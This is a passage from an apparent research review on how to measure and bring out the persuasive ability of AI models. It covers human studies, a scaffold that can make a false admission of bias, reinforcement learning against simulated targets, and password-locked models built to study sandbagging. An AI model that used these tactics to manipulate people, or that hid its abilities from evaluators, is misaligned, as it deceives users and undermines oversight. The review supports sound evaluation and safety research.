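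The strategies may still work well when people use them. In the version of the study published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues caution that listening and storytelling may be less effective when an AI uses them, for instance if people see it as less empathic.

### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried two kinds of persuasion training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, they trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would change. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This method leaves the persuader's weights unchanged, so it works more like a scaffold than fine-tuning.

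They tested both methods on a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, and a large one. Imitation added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Selecting replies added 2.32 points to a starting effect of 7.3, a gain of almost a third. It raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

On models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, selection added only 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from. A simplified calculation illustrates this. The best of 12 random drafts is on average 1.63 standard deviations better than a typical draft, so if the effects follow a normal distribution:

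expected gain = 1.63 × spread of the drafts × correlation between predicted and true effects

If the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and the reward model's predictions correlate with them at 0.5, the gain from selection is about 1.6 points. If the standard deviation is only 0.5 points, the gain is 0.4 points.

The measured gains are probably a lower bound, because the reward model compared only drafts from the same prompt. Drafts from different prompts, such as an information-heavy draft, a story and a moral appeal, would have given it more variety to choose from. Fine-tuning these Llama models on successful conversations didn't make them more persuasive, and a developer that tried only that could have wrongly concluded that no training would.

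### Size, personalization and format

Larger models persuaded better, by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The increase was clearest among open models to which the researchers had given identical chat training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the researchers believe was the same size. By the fitted line, a developer would need about 160 times the computing power to gain as much from size alone:

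10^(3.5 / 1.59) ≈ 160

Personalization had little effect. The researchers gave models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in the later experiments also details such as age, education and party. This added 0.43 points across all methods, and no single method added more than 1. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had also found no significant advantage when GPT-4 tailored single messages to the reader.

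Conversation persuaded people much more than a written message did. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and talking with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. For GPT-4o, the message moved people by 6.1 points and conversation added 2.9. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their study was smaller, so it may have missed a difference of this size. It also tested controversial issues in the United States, and the difference may depend on the topic.

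The table compares the main gains. The relative gain is the added points divided by the starting effect.

| Change in setup or model | Points added | Starting effect | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 | 52% |
| Newer company training (GPT-4o) | 3.5 | 8.6 | 41% |
| Reply selection (Llama models) | 2.3 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 2.3 | 8.3 | 27% |
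| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 | 10.6 | 15% |
| Reply selection (company-trained models) | 0.6 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Personalization | 0.4 | 8.5 | 5% |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, training and personalization. They used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each conversation would be, without using that conversation's own outcome, and picked the 500 with the highest predictions. Leaving out the outcome avoids most of the inflation that comes from trying many setups and reporting the best. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed, the shift was about 26 points. The 6.5-point difference shows that an average setup understates the achievable effect, but part of it comes from using a better model, so it isn't an elicitation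 gap for any single model.

### Why facts worked

To find out why some conditions persuaded better, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. The count would include "Rents in Leeds rose by 8% last year" but not "everyone deserves a decent home". GPT-4o did the counting, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

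Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of attitude change. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the study's conditions, and 75% among the company-trained models.

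The researchers randomized the prompts but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone, structure or confidence. Their own figures suggest that claims are only part of the explanation. Reply selection added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for:

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

The actual gain was 2.32 points. Unless claims matter far more for these models than they do on average, the reward model was mostly selecting for something else, perhaps better-chosen claims or better timing.

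### The loss of accuracy

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. It rated 81% of all claims above 50, but the share was lower in the most persuasive setups. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 62%, compared with 78% with the other prompts. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, models made 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

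The evidence is against the idea that the models persuaded better because they lied more. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of claims by almost 5 percentage points without a significant change in persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for ever more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

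A message with more claims can also contain a larger number of accurate ones, even if its accuracy rate is lower. At 62% accuracy, 25 claims include about 15 accurate ones, compared with about 8 for 10 claims at 78%. A model that declines to invent evidence could therefore still persuade well on an ordinary policy question, where each side has plenty of true facts to cite. It would be at more of a disadvantage when arguing for a conspiracy theory, and GPT-4o's effect fell by more than half when Costello and colleagues told it to stay accurate while promoting such theories.

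### When small models fail to do the task

The group's earlier work on model size shows that a low persuasion score can have a much more basic cause than weak arguments. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, such as affirmative action and veterans' healthcare. They randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read an AI-written message, a human-written one or none, and then measured agreement with the position the messages supported.

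Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count. For a tenfold increase in size this comes to:

1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points

Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters would add 2.9 points by this estimate, and so would going from 70 to 700 billion. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models at the time.

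The researchers then looked for features that could explain why larger models were more persuasive. Message length, readability, emotional language and moral language did not reliably predict persuasion, but task completion did. Task completion was scored out of 3, based on whether a message was legible, stayed on the issue and argued for the assigned side. The researchers estimated that models averaging 2 or less were entirely unpersuasive. After they adjusted for task completion, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

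A message that goes off topic or argues for the wrong side isn't a successful attempt, so a small model could score low even if its usable messages were quite persuasive. Its attempt rate in the score formula would be low because it often fails at the task, not because it refuses. A tester who counts only refusals would miss this and attribute the whole shortfall to weak arguments.

Adjusting for task completion doesn't prove that size has no other effect. Task completion and size rose together, so their effects are hard to separate with 24 models, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. The leading models already had perfect task-completion scores, so better task completion could not make them more persuasive. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, limits its conclusions to a single exposure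 to a written message. In the later conversations of the levers study, larger models were still more persuasive, perhaps because a conversation requires a model to stay coherent for longer and answer objections.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Attitude change in points is easier to interpret when compared with what skilled people achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets. In the first three, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and the targets rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers didn't tell targets whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

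The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All used the information strategy that had done best in the levers study. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, the two Claude models were the strongest persuaders.

The human persuaders had considerable help. The researchers found their "selected laypeople" through a four-round tournament among 1,154 crowd workers. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The median professional canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations.

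| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment. By the same comparison, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. For coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its prompt, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the target, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 54% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

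No individual did better than the AI's average of 13.9 points either. The highest estimate for a person was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving targets a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. An earlier version of the paper, which Import AI quotes, put the ratio at nearly three. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

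Claude had a different prompt in this experiment, with instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because earlier work had found that general information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. A tester who uses the best prompt for changing opinions may therefore underelicit a model in a test of donations.

Most of the effect on opinions was temporary. When the researchers contacted targets again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on new donations after about four and a half months.

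### The AI at human speed

In the first two experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition that held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

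The models were bad at keeping to a word count. Some consistently wrote too much and others too little, so each day the researchers gave each model a new target that would correct its average by the end of the experiment:

new target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × model's average so far) / (1 − share of data collected)

If a model has averaged 60 words over the first half of the conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words.

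Under these limits the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval about ±1.7). The unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the limited one, so the limits removed about 30% of its effect. They also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Targets rated the limited AI much lower on how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, and somewhat lower on how well it had understood them.

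The drop in claims fits the idea that information density drives persuasion. In these two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in effect across the human and AI conditions. Claims also predicted persuasion better than word count did, so the AI's long messages weren't persuasive just because of their length. This is somewhat reassuring, because even meaningless padding raised persuasion rates with simulated targets.

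The number of claims explains the tie less well. Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, against 12 for the limited AI, yet they were equally persuasive. They may have chosen better claims, or persuaded in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of speed from that of length, because it limited both at once. A long message that arrives after 92 seconds might work as well as an instant one, or people might lose interest while they wait.

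### Whether speed and volume count as skill

The AI may have beaten the debaters only because it typed faster, which is hardly a persuasive skill. The tie partly supports this explanation, as does the design of the chat platform, which kept human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Debaters who could paste in ready-made arguments might have closed part of the gap.

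The limited AI still matched champion debaters who had spent about 16 hours on paid preparation, including eight hours of coaching against it. Speed and volume explain the AI's lead over the debaters, but not how it reached their level. Finding relevant facts on any of ten issues and fitting them to what someone has just said is also an ability, even if a computer does it quickly. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

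The limited AI may also have been underelicited. It used the information strategy, which researchers had selected for conversations without a tight word limit. In messages of about 50 words, a single well-chosen example or a question might work better than several facts. The tie is therefore a lower bound on how well these models can persuade at human speed.

Whether to impose such limits depends on what a test is for. They make sense for comparing the quality of arguments, or for predicting how a model would do on a platform with short messages. In a test meant to estimate what a fraudster or a campaign could do in an ordinary text chat, they remove an advantage that the user would have with no extra effort. Tests without limits may instead overestimate persuasion, since these targets were paid to take part and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and people elsewhere may not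 read that much.

### Which results carry over to reasoning models

All the AI persuaders in the comparison with experts except GPT-4o can reason before they answer. The paper's main text doesn't state whether thinking was on. The unrestricted replies appeared within a second, which leaves almost no time for a chain of thought, so thinking was probably off or very brief. Several models with reasoning training persuaded people extremely well, which is strong evidence against a general inability to persuade among such models. The results can't show whether a chain of thought helps or hurts persuasion.

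The information prompt, which worked best in the levers study, doesn't reliably carry over to newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested it on such models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The second experiment covered college tuition for illegal immigrants and the minimum wage, and each model argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who ended up on its side.

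| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranked first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. A tester who used the best prompt from the levers study would have measured about half the effect that GPT-5 had with a simple request to persuade. Unwillingness can't explain the drop, because the models complied in every conversation except one, in which Claude presented both sides.

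The individual estimates have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, so the exact ranking could easily change. But Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their first experiment, where the information prompt cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. GPT-4.1 is a chat model, so reasoning training is unlikely to be the cause. The cause may be something else about OpenAI's newer models, since the same prompt had worked especially well on GPT-4o.

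Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation by having GPT-5.2 rate the strategies in 4,790 conversations. GPT-5 with the plain prompt stood out for suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, and opinions changed more in conversations with more of these suggestions. The change of opinion could have led to the suggestions, because a model is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded. Opinions did not change more in conversations that used more sources and numbers, which seems to contradict the levers study. One possible reason is that the newer models wrote a median of 757 words per conversation across the two prompts, and further evidence may add little when a conversation already contains plenty.

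None of these studies randomly assigned people to talk to the same model with thinking on or off. The levers study also didn't try supervised fine-tuning or reply selection on a dedicated reasoning model. Selection might add little if such models write very similar drafts, as the company-trained chat models seemed to, but it might add a lot if their first drafts are usually poor. In the human-speed condition, the AI had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Researchers could test thinking there by letting the model reason during the wait in half of the conversations and checking whether it then beats the coached debaters.

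## Scaffolds and social training in simulated conversations

Because simulated targets are cheap, researchers can use them to test elaborate scaffolds and to train persuaders over thousands of conversations. However, a higher score may only mean that the persuader has learned what persuades the particular model simulating the target.

### A scaffold that models the listener's beliefs

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a scaffold on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. It concerns what someone with private information should say to a rational listener who knows the speaker has an agenda.

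In one of the paper's scenarios, Alice wants her neighbour Bob to try vertical farming. Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that it would work. He would gain 1 unit if it worked, lose 5 if it failed, and stay at 0 if he changed nothing. Without further information, his expected result from trying it is:

(0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × −5) = −0.2

Bob therefore says no. Now suppose that Alice knows whether it would work. Bob believes that she always recommends it if it would, and also recommends it 30% of the time if it wouldn't. When she recommends it, he updates his belief with Bayes' rule:

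chance that it works = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.93

expected result = (0.93 × 1) + (0.07 × −5) ≈ 0.58

Bob now says yes, even though he knows that Alice sometimes misleads him. If she were always honest, she would get a yes in 80% of cases. With the false recommendations she gets one in 86%. She could go further, up to the point where accepting is no longer worthwhile for him:

highest rate of false recommendations = (0.8 × 1) / (0.2 × 5) = 0.8

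At that rate Alice would get a yes in up to 96% of cases. Above it, Bob would do better to ignore her.

The theory assumes that Bob knows Alice's rate before she speaks, which is rarely true in ordinary conversation. In He and colleagues' scaffold, the persuader states the rate in the message. The persuader first estimates what the listener believes and stands to gain or lose, then works out how much bias it can admit to. In the message, it gives some background, admits the bias, recommends the proposal and explains why accepting still makes sense. One version shows the calculations, and another puts the same reasoning into everyday language.

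Nothing requires the persuader to follow the rate it states. If Alice claimed a rate of 30% but recommended vertical farming every time, a trusting Bob would still lose 0.2 units on average. The test scores only whether the target accepts, so it does not penalize a false admission.

The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the target accepted, when the persuader had to estimate the numbers from the scenario. He and colleagues averaged the results over five target models and 100 scenarios. The rhetorical prompt suggested tactics such as emotional appeals.

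| Persuader | Plain prompt | Rhetorical prompt | Scaffold with calculations | Scaffold in everyday language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 77 | 93 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking on) | 84 | 86 | 87 | 96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86 | 83 | 84 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 79 | 80 | 89 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74 | 73 | 76 | 90 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 72 | 74 | 72 | 80 |

The everyday version scored 8 to 16 points higher than the plain prompt. GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 13 points higher with the everyday version but 6 points lower with the rhetorical prompt. It also did worse with the information prompt in the experiments on people, so general advice on how to persuade may be a poor way to elicit GPT-5's persuasive ability.

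Most of GPT-5's gain came from the harder targets. With the plain prompt, it already persuaded the smallest target 98% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement. The everyday scaffold raised its success rate against another copy of GPT-5 from 65% to 93%.

The paper also reports a much larger gain for GPT-5, from 63% to 98%, in a version where the persuader received the numbers. That comparison is less fair because the plain prompt forbade the model to mention any benefits of the proposal or drawbacks of the status quo, which left it with little to say. The scaffold with calculations had the same restriction, but the model could use the calculations as its argument.

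### Why the scaffold works on other models

He and colleagues tested whether the targets followed the calculations by replacing them with wrong or irrelevant ones in the same format. Among targets that knew the theory, the correct version succeeded 80% of the time, the irrelevant version 75% and the wrong version 56%. The targets noticed errors, but much of the effect seems to come from the look of a calculation, since irrelevant ones worked almost as well as correct ones.

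The everyday version has a different problem, which is that its vaguer wording seems to have made targets trust the persuader more than the persuader's own admission justified. In a further 9,720 conversations, the researchers asked targets how often the persuader would recommend a bad option. On a scale where 1 means as often as a good option, the targets' estimates were about 0.09 too low after everyday messages and about right after messages with calculations.

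A suspicious target can also undo most of the gain. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, success fell from 97% to 33% when the target considered why the persuader was making this admission. It rose to 57% when the persuader addressed that suspicion directly.

The only evidence from people comes from 25 AI researchers who compared messages. They judged the scaffold's message more persuasive than a message from one of the ordinary prompts in 61% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 51% to 70%. None of them had to make the decision themselves, so the scaffold's effect on people's choices is unknown.

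### Training on social outcomes

By reporting its opinion after every attempt, a simulated target can also supply the automatic reward that reinforcement learning on persuasion otherwise lacks.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) rewarded changes of opinion directly. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to reach goals in a wider range of social situations. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) rewarded both the target's decision and its gradual change of mind.

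| Study | Model trained | Score | Before | After | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and You | Llama 3.2 3B | Change on a 7-point scale after three rounds | 0.21 | 0.38 | Checked whether the target's changes of opinion were plausible |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Goal score out of 10 on hard tasks | 6.76 | 7.81 | Rated transcripts |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Full agreement | 5.0% | 52.5% | None |

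**Opinion change.** Cheng and You trained a persuader to argue for debatable claims. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, chose one of seven positions from strongly oppose to strongly support, and the reward was the change in its position. Training helped in three-round conversations but made almost no difference to single messages, where the average change in position rose from −0.01 to 0.03.

The trained model still persuaded far less than larger models with no persuasion training. Over three rounds, GPT-4o moved the same target by 0.62 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 moved it by 1.27, the most of any model tested.

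**Open-ended social goals.** Yu and colleagues used SOTOPIA, a role-playing environment in which two models play characters with private goals. In one example, Donovan wants Noah to watch a comedy with him. He argues for it and offers to buy bubble tea, and a rater gives him 9 out of 10 for reaching his goal. Other tasks involve negotiation or working together. An earlier method, *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), used GPT-4's ratings as a training signal.

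A rating for a whole conversation doesn't show which messages earned it. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and give every message a share of the credit between 0 and 1:

message reward = goal score × credit

A message with a credit of 0.5 in Donovan's conversation would earn a reward of 4.5. The researchers also rewarded messages for improving the relationship and for learning about the other character. They trained a second model to predict these rewards and used its predictions to train the persuader. When GPT-4o assigned credit without seeing how the conversation ended, the final score was 6.69, slightly below the starting point. *SAVOIR* (2026) divides credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors.

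The 6.76 in the table is the score of a Qwen model already trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, not the original Qwen model. With GPT-4o as the partner, the fully trained model scored 7.17, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. *Sotopia-RL* also quotes a score of 7.50 for *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), which trains a model to choose how much to reason before each reply. That model writes more than 640 tokens per message on average, so the extra reasoning takes more compute. The training methods also differ, so the higher score can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

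In the study by Liu and colleagues, the target has a hidden reason to resist, such as a threat to its identity or a dislike of pressure. After each reply, the software copies the conversation and, in the copy, asks the target three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuasion is effective, and whether the target has become more open. The score for each question is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", so it ranges from −1 to 1. The reward for the turn is half the average change in these scores.

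In one conversation, a lab manager wants a senior researcher to repeat an experiment before publishing. When the manager proposes a 30-day plan with no forms or committees, the three scores rise from −0.98, −1.00 and −0.96 to 0.99, −0.64 and 1.00:

reward = (1.97 + 0.36 + 1.96) / (3 × 2) ≈ 0.72

The persuader also earns 3 points for full agreement and 1 for conditional agreement, and loses 1 for no decision and 3 for a rejection. The quality of its strategy can add or subtract up to 2 more points. The best version came after about 3,800 practice conversations.

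Before training, the model's most common problem was conversations ending without a decision, which happened 66% of the time. The target rejected its proposal only 4% of the time. The trained model typically asked about the target's concerns first, then offered a concrete plan and asked for a commitment.

Changing the target's beliefs was not enough to get agreement. With the belief reward alone, only 19.2% of conversations ended in full agreement. When both rewards were kept but the weight on belief was doubled, the target's final belief score was as high as in the best version, but agreement fell from 52.5% to 30.0%. If targets had only been asked how open they felt, the two versions would have scored equally. Questions about the target's concerns raised the belief score without reliably leading to agreement, while practical details did the reverse.

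### Cheap and costly methods

*Sotopia-RL* found that training with a reward model raised the goal score more than using the same reward model to choose among drafts. Picking the best of several drafts from the imitation-trained model raised the score only from 6.76 to 6.85, while reinforcement learning raised it to 7.81. Other reward models chose better drafts, but the score never rose above 7.20.

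Choosing among drafts is limited to messages the model already writes. The imitation-trained model averaged 37 words per message and the fully trained model averaged 77, so the drafts probably included few messages like the fully trained model's. In the experiments on people, however, choosing among drafts worked better than imitation training.

The training also took fairly little compute. Yu and colleagues report about an hour on one GPU for imitation, five hours on four for the reward model and 24 hours on eight for reinforcement learning, or 213 GPU-hours in total. A small research group could run this, so a tester who allows for misuse by a well-organised group should probably include such training in the budget.

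Tracking a conversation partner's intentions gives smaller gains. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) gave Qwen2.5 7B a running estimate of its partner's intentions, with no further training. The model's overall SOTOPIA score rose by 9.0% on all tasks and 4.1% on the hard ones. The model with this estimate also slightly outscored a version that knew the partner's true intentions, so the gain can't come only from reading the partner accurately. The paper attributes this result to more flexible behaviour under uncertainty.

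A planning step may not help a small model. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) prompted a 4-billion-parameter model to infer the other side's preferences and predict its response before acting. The prompt alone did not improve the model's negotiating. Training on examples of this reasoning made the model much better at inferring preferences and predicting responses.

Training a model to imitate a stronger persuader can make up for its lack of skill with a particular method. In the version where the persuader received the numbers, Qwen3-0.6B succeeded only 51% of the time with the calculation scaffold. After training on about 1,700 successful messages from DeepSeek-V3.1, it succeeded 95% of the time. A tester who tried the scaffold on the untrained model could have wrongly concluded that the method doesn't work.

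### Social skill or one target's weakness

If training taught a general skill, the gain should persist when the conversation partner changes. Yu and colleagues tested their model on the hard tasks with five different partners.

| Partner | Imitation-trained model | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained model | 6.76 | 7.75 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
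| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.88 | 7.64 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 6.38 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.71 | 0.17 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the model did not overfit to its partner. The gain is always positive, but it is far larger with GPT-4o than with Claude, and GPT-4o also produced the training conversations and assigned the credit.

*SocialRL* (2026) later tested the same method against four opponents, with less favourable results. The goal score was higher than an imitation-trained model's with two opponents (6.92 versus 5.17 and 4.68 versus 3.94), about the same with a third (4.43 versus 4.49), and lower with the fourth (4.34 versus 5.11). A tester who used only one of these opponents could have reported a large improvement or a loss, depending on which one.

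The scorer can have weaknesses too. All five models that Yu and colleagues tried as judges preferred the trained model to SOTOPIA-π, which was trained by imitation. GPT-4o rated the trained model 0.97 points higher, but human raters put the difference at 0.48 points, based on only 28 conversations per model. Some of GPT-4o's higher rating may reflect a preference for longer messages, because the trained model wrote more than twice as much.

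Cheng and You's model also improved, though unevenly, with targets it had not been trained on. Using whichever training method worked better for each target, the average change over three rounds rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points with Mistral 7B and from 0.80 to 0.87 with Qwen2.5 7B. The choice of target affected the results more than the training did. Even before training, the 3-billion-parameter persuader moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama target.

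Liu and colleagues report the strongest transfer result. Their model won full agreement in 75% of conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5, although it had trained only against Qwen3-14B. When GPT-5.6 Luna was the persuader, it won full agreement in 38% and 28% of conversations with the same two targets, respectively. However, all the targets had instructions to follow the same decision procedure, which included accepting once the persuader had resolved every concern. The trained model may have learned to satisfy that procedure, which people don't follow.

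The version with double weight on belief overfit. Over 20 training steps, its agreement rate kept rising in practice conversations but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% on new scenarios. A developer tracking only the practice score would have missed this decline and kept training.

To show a gain in social skill, a study would therefore have to vary both the target's instructions and the model behind it, and use a judge that played no part in training. It should also compare messages of equal length and include nonsense controls, like the irrelevant calculations. Many studies vary much less. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), for instance, used GPT-4o as the partner in all its main experiments and varied the partner only in an extra test.

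More realistic simulated targets would help. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains language models to update their beliefs according to mathematical models of human judgement, including some in which people favour conclusions they like. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares a simulated target with 84 human cases from conversations in which persuaders earned $1 for every 20 percentage points of opinion change.

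The most convincing evidence would come from comparing how much the model changes people's views or choices before and after training. None of the three reinforcement learning studies measured this. They also trained only chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so they can't show how much a frontier reasoning model would gain. Such a model might gain less because it already persuades well, as DeepSeek-R1 did, or more because it can plan a conversation in ways a small model can't.

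## Methods for finding ability that a first test missed

A tester who fine-tunes a model and sees no improvement can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the training failed to bring it out. Researchers can check a method by trying it on a model in which they have deliberately hidden an ability and measuring how much of that ability it recovers.

### Models with a planted ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* tested fine-tuning this way in 2024. The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They hid skill at writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code, then tried to recover each skill without the password. Later studies measure success as the share of the gap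 that a method recovers:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a locked model answers 10% of questions correctly without the password and 90% with it, the gap is 80 percentage points. If fine-tuning raises the locked model's score to 74%, it closes 64 of those points, so the recovery is 80%.

On tasks with long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model much less than a full solution. Training on one group of problems usually restored performance on the others, even when the groups had different passwords.

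The quality of the training examples mattered more than their number. Training on a weaker model's answers often left performance far below the full level, no matter how many answers were used. On explaining mistakes in code, the task most like writing an argument, performance also stayed well below that level after training on good reference explanations. It came close only when the examples came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate. Someone testing an unfamiliar model has no such examples.

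The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write good examples but a program can recognize a correct answer. In one version, they ran 50 rounds in which the model wrote 640 answers and was trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the model's coding ability, but it worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce.

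*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared more methods and added circuit-broken models, whose extra training disrupts their internal activity when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in that study, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and that steering the model's internal activity failed.

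### What the 2026 studies changed

Le and colleagues repeated the comparison on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap. Adding random noise to the weights, which had looked promising earlier, recovered at most 3%.

Researchers found that steering works if it sets a model's internal activity to a particular value instead of just pushing it in some direction. They recorded the activity while the model answered honestly and while it hid its ability, and used the average difference as a direction. In one small model, the activity was at −28 along that direction when the model hid its ability and +68 when it answered honestly. Accuracy stayed low until they had moved the activity about 60% of the way, then rose sharply, so a small push did nothing. Setting the activity to its honest value recovered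 94–101% of the accuracy gap across eleven models. The method requires access to the model's internal activity and a few examples of honest behaviour, which may be hard to get from a model that never shows its ability.

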